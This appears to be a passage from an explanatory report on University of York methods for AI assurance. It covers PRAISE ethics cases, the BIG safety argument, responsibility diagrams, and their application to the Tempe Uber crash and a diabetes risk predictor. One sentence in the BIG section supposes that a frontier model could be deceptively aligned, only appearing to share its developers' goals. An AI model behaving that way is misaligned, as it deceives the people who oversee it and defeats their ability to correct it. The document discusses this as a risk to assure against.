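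TEA is not simply a rival to York's work, because York's programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation paid for the 2024 report, and Habli, Kaas, Porter and Ryan are among its authors. According to the University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024), the partners also held workshops with regulators and policymakers, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and NHS England. These bodies can represent the public interest, but consulting them does not replace consulting patients.

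Teams can use the method, which comes with free software for building cases, to argue for one ethical goal at a time. Burr and colleagues give two examples, both about fairness: a system that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, and a set of tools for analysing heart images. *Fair by design* (2024) also uses TEA to argue that a clinical decision support system is fair. A claim about fairness alone is easier to support than a claim about everything that matters ethically. But a system can be fair and still invade people's privacy, so someone has to combine the separate arguments, as PRAISE is meant to do.

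Participation from the start has a clear advantage when the template itself is the problem. Clinicians who helped design the Dora argument might have made responsibility a main heading, whereas PRAISE leaves it to a separate argument. But every group may produce a different structure, which would make it harder for a regulator to compare cases or notice that one has no section on harm.

*E-LENS* (2025) takes a third approach and builds the ethics case from users' requirements. The case's central claim is that an AI model meets a defined set of ethical requirements for the place where it will operate. A reviewer can check that more easily than whether anyone could reasonably reject a deployment. But the result depends heavily on who counts as a user. For the hiring system that *E-LENS* uses as its example, requirements from recruiters alone could leave out what matters to applicants.

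### PRAISE inside the BIG argument

York has since made PRAISE part of a larger safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument meant to be balanced (dealing with safety alongside other ethical issues), integrated (joining social, ethical and technical work) and grounded (building on established safety practice).

PRAISE provides the ethical part, and the other two components are technical. SACE covers autonomous systems in complex environments, and AMLAS covers the machine learning inside them. The principle of non-maleficence links the three. For example, AMLAS evidence that engineers trained a robo-taxi's pedestrian detector on suitable data helps show that the taxi will not cause unjustified harm. The PRAISE argument covers that harm alongside the benefits, the limits on autonomy and who bears the risk. A good technical safety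 case therefore supports an ethics case but is not enough on its own.

York says that BIG also supports the safe deployment of frontier models. PRAISE is much harder to apply to these models than to Dora, because its top claim needs a stated purpose, a setting and a list of affected people. Dora has all three. A general-purpose model might both answer patients' questions and write advertisements, and its developer cannot list everyone it will affect. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) start from BIG and accept that such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context.

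One solution is to write an ethics case for each use. A hospital that wanted a general-purpose model to phone its patients could fill in PRAISE much as the Dora team did, using evidence from the developer about how the model behaves. This would not deal with dangers that come from the model as a whole. In their later paper on frontier safety cases, Feakins and colleagues give two examples: a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' goals. The hospital could not rule out either by studying its own phone calls, so the developer would still need to make a safety case for the model itself.

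## How to work out who is responsible for what an AI system does

PRAISE has no principle of responsibility. Porter and colleagues left it out because responsibility needs its own methods, particularly legal ones, and they expected a separate responsibility argument to connect to PRAISE later. York's research council project on responsibility aimed to produce this argument. According to the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)*, the project's main output would be a "responsibility assurance case", which would use evidence to argue that the tracing and allocation of responsibility for a system are sufficient and complete.

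The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines tracing responsibility as following an outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. It defines allocating responsibility as giving people roles and working out in advance who would be legally liable or morally responsible if something went wrong. York's researchers have produced a vocabulary for discussing responsibility and a way to show it in diagrams, but York is not known to have published a finished responsibility case.

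### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* starts from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as a collision. An asterisk marks anything a machine did or failed to do, so an "omission*" is a failure by software to act.

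The word "responsible" then has four senses, which the paper adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

| Sense | What it means | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | A was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce O |
| Role | A's role carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | None, but a good assignment is clear, suits the context, is achievable and does not conflict with A's other duties |
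| Legal liability | A faces punishment or has to pay compensation | For most crimes, A did the forbidden act with the required state of mind. For negligence, A breached a duty of care, and the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty |
| Moral: attributability | O was A's doing | A was a cause of O, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result |
| Moral: accountability | A deserves blame for O | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care |

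The causal test is easy to meet. Suppose a robo-taxi with a dirty camera hits a cyclist who has no lights on a dark road. The dirt, the darkness and the missing lights were each a cause if all three together were enough for the crash and no two of them would have been. In that case, the cyclist and whoever forgot to clean the camera were both causes of the crash, but neither is necessarily to blame. NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it sounds like an accusation. *Unravelling* keeps the word but treats causation as only one condition of blame.

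The paper treats causation as necessary for liability and for both kinds of moral responsibility. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability requires a moral duty or standard that the actor failed to meet. An AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks, but it has no duties and cannot be liable or morally responsible. It is not a legal person, and the paper argues that it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act differently. A company that blames its algorithm for harm has identified a cause, but not who is liable or morally responsible.

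The paper's main example is a fictitious collision in which a crewless cargo ship loses contact with its remote operator, switches to autonomous control and hits a crewed vessel, killing several people. The failure to steer the ship away is not morally attributable to the operator, who could not send it a signal without a connection. If the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew but didn't, that is a separate omission, for which the operator may fairly be blamed.

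The claim that liability requires causation is less secure. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, as the hospital was for its careless porter, even if the employer breached no duty of its own. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) write in *What's my role?* that this can happen without any causal contribution. The hospital was arguably a cause under the easy test, since it hired the porter and supplied the trolley, but the same can't be said of an insurer that has to pay for a self-driving car's crash under the UK's 2018 Act. A more accurate claim is that someone or something must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party that pays.

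In the ship example, *Unravelling* identifies the causes before it looks for liability. If a team using the formula considered only those causes, it could leave out an employer or insurer, which may be best able to compensate the victim.

### How to draw a responsibility diagram

Many projects already use a chart that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each major task. Ryan and colleagues consider such charts too coarse for an AI system's supply chain or for a dispute about liability. For their own diagrams, they adapt a notation that other researchers designed for practical operations, such as managing a fire, and add the people and institutions that develop and regulate the AI system.

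A team that includes engineers, lawyers and specialists in the system's field, such as clinicians, would draw a diagram roughly as follows:

1. List the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operating and developing the system.
2. List the tasks and duties in operation, and the resources that people or machines produce or use, such as a warning or a patient record. Then work back to the development tasks behind them.
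3. Draw the planned model. Arrows show who is responsible for each task, who uses each resource and who is subordinate to whom.
4. Go through the tasks and resources with a list of guidewords, asking how each could fail and whom the failure would affect.
5. Redraw the model with the failures marked. Change the labels on the arrows where a role has turned into causation, moral responsibility or liability, and add any task that would reduce the risk.

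Safety engineers have long used guidewords to prompt one another. In a chemical plant, "too much" might lead someone to ask what happens if a valve stays open. For responsibility, Ryan and colleagues use the following:

| Guideword | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has the job of checking the software tools used to build a medical predictor |
| Late | A car warns its driver too late to avoid a crash |
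| Overloaded | A doctor has to catch the predictor's mistakes during an ordinary appointment |
| Misassigned | A task goes to someone without the training to do it |
| Insufficient | The records used to train the predictor have gaps |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The predictor and the doctor reach opposite conclusions |
| Incorrect | A patient receives the wrong treatment |

A team can redraw one planned model in several ways, because a late warning may have different consequences from a missing one. The team can use the method before deployment to look for problems or after an accident to explain what happened.

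### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going and warned the driver late. The car had only limited ability to brake by itself and relied on the safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late.

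In the planned diagram, the software warns of collisions and the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Uber develops the software, assesses its risks, and trains and monitors the driver. It also has a moral obligation to maintain a good safety culture. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, oversees the testing. York's analysis of what happened looks like this:

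| Actor | What went wrong | Responsibility | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watched the road too little and intervened late | Moral and causal | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Assessed risks poorly, barely monitored the driver and had a weak safety culture | Moral and causal | No criminal charge; settled the family's civil claim |
| Regulator | Provided too little oversight | Causal | None |
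| Software | Gave a late warning | Causal only | Cannot be liable |
| Pedestrian | Crossed illegally in front of the car | Causal | None |

Only the driver was convicted of a crime. *Unravelling* accepts that she was negligent but uses her case to illustrate a liability sink, because investigators had also documented serious engineering failures. Uber reached a civil settlement without admitting liability, and Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test in court who is liable for such accidents.

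The table follows the analysis that Ryan and colleagues published in 2025, except that the regulator's entry comes from their 2023 version. They judged Uber less harshly in that earlier version. They held the driver accountable, meaning that she deserved blame. They considered Uber's weak safety culture attributable to the company, but treated Uber as only a cause of the poor risk assessment. Its staff feared for the organisation's survival, and some felt unable to raise safety concerns, so the poor assessment was arguably not voluntary.

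This treated the driver harshly and the company leniently. Pressure from an employer may excuse an engineer, but it does little to excuse the employer.

The 2025 version replaces accountability and attributability with answerability. An actor is answerable if others can fairly ask it to justify what it did, whether or not it deserves blame. Under this definition, Uber is answerable for the risk assessment, and its staff can mention the pressure when they explain themselves. The definition also seems to cover the regulator, since anyone could fairly ask why it left safety assessments voluntary.

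Ryan and colleagues made the change partly because of discussions with practitioners. They thought the older terms could sound too condemnatory, and good safety practice depends on people reporting mistakes without fear. The new term corrects the imbalance between Uber and the driver, but it gives both the same label and does not show whose justification is better. York has not yet developed firm criteria for applying it. *Unravelling*, published in a journal in 2025, still uses attributability and accountability, so a team has to choose between two sets of York terms.

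Both versions also show Uber as a single actor, because the public reports did not name the individuals behind its decisions. The diagram can show that Uber should explain its risk assessment but not who at Uber should do so, which leaves the problem of many hands unsolved.

### The diabetes predictor

York's other main case concerns possible future harm from a tool its researchers have been developing. The tool estimates whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a further condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician consults it as a second opinion during an appointment. It does not recommend treatment, but a wrong prediction could influence the clinician to treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one.

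The tool learned from ordinary patient records that many clinics had kept over many years. Where the records included patients' backgrounds, about 20 came from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the less deprived group. The tool may therefore make more mistakes about people who already have more difficulty getting healthcare.

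It is hard to say who is responsible for the gaps. Clinical staff kept the records to look after patients, and it was nobody's job to collect data to train an AI system. A single missed blood test makes almost no difference to the database, so it would be unreasonable to call any one clinician a significant cause.

Ryan and colleagues therefore add a task to the diagram, "compensation for bias", and give it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values. The developer is answerable for any bias that remains, and can give a good answer by showing that they reduced the bias as far as possible and told users about the rest.

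Judging by these figures, this task seems to require more than filling gaps. If every record has the same number of entries, the 20 to 1 ratio in records becomes about 22 to 1 in usable data (20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.85). Filling every gap perfectly would only bring it back to 20 to 1. The developer would also need more records from deprived patients, or would have to warn clinicians that it had too few.

Because the clinician makes the final decision, they can still become a liability sink, like the doctor using AI Clinician. A warning about bias would help them question a low-risk result for a deprived patient and justify overruling it. But it could also help a lawyer argue that a clinician who accepted a wrong result should have known better.

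The 2023 analysis shows how easily work can shift to the clinician. The published extract lists seven possible problems, and the suggested remedies for four of them include giving priority to the clinician's expertise. Ryan and colleagues recognise that such tasks could overload the clinician and lengthen appointments. The tool lists the features that most influenced each prediction, but this may not help much if the same features influence high-risk and low-risk results similarly.

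Changes to product liability law could reduce the legal burden on clinicians. *Unravelling* cites a study that advises health services to use only AI tools that present information without making recommendations until that law has changed. The European Union has since made part of this change through its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. Courts will be able to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers will also lose the defence that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from software updates under their control.

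The directive does not cover every kind of claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue on the basis of fault, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal. Neither directive would help a patient suing in England.

### Whether a gap can be welcome

This work assumes that responsibility gaps are worth closing, but Munch, Mainz and Bjerring value the gaps because they spare people unfair blame and hard decisions. York's researchers replied that unclear responsibility makes unfair blame more likely.

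The Tempe case supports York's answer, because uncertainty about what Uber owed the public did not protect the driver. But there can be a gap in responsibility even when it is clear who was responsible for what. If a careful investigation of an accident found that everyone had done their job well and nobody could have foreseen it, it would be right to blame no one. A responsibility diagram could help to establish that, so York's method is compatible with part of what Munch and colleagues value.

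York's answer deals less with the burden of deciding. Some doctors might be glad to leave a painful choice to a machine, but the diabetes predictor would not relieve them of it, because they would still have to decide and would also have to judge its prediction. If a system did take over the choice, someone else would have to decide whether to trust it with patients. Answerability suits that situation because people can ask for an explanation of that decision without assuming that anyone deserves blame.

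### What York has tested

India Education Diary's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* reported that, when York announced the project, it planned 30 months of work and an evaluation through real-world case studies with clinicians, engineers, regulators and the public. In a paper added to York's repository in November 2025, Ryan and colleagues report positive early feedback from experts but acknowledge that a formal study with safety practitioners, or a trial on a real safety case, would still be valuable. No such trial is known to have followed.

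The two main cases are weak tests of the method. The researchers drew the Tempe diagrams using the accident report, so the diagrams cannot show that the method would have revealed Uber's problems in advance. In the diabetes case, they analysed a tool they were developing. They suggest checking whether their analysis had identified the right problems if the tool is ever involved in an accident.

A quicker test would be to give safety engineers the plans for a system that later had an accident, without telling them what happened. Half could use York's diagrams and half their usual methods, and an independent panel could compare the problems each group found with those in the accident report.

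The project intended a finished responsibility case to show that the allocation of responsibility is complete, but Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to record every decision that could affect an AI system's safety. Their diagrams include only key relationships, so the people making the case would also have to justify what they left out.
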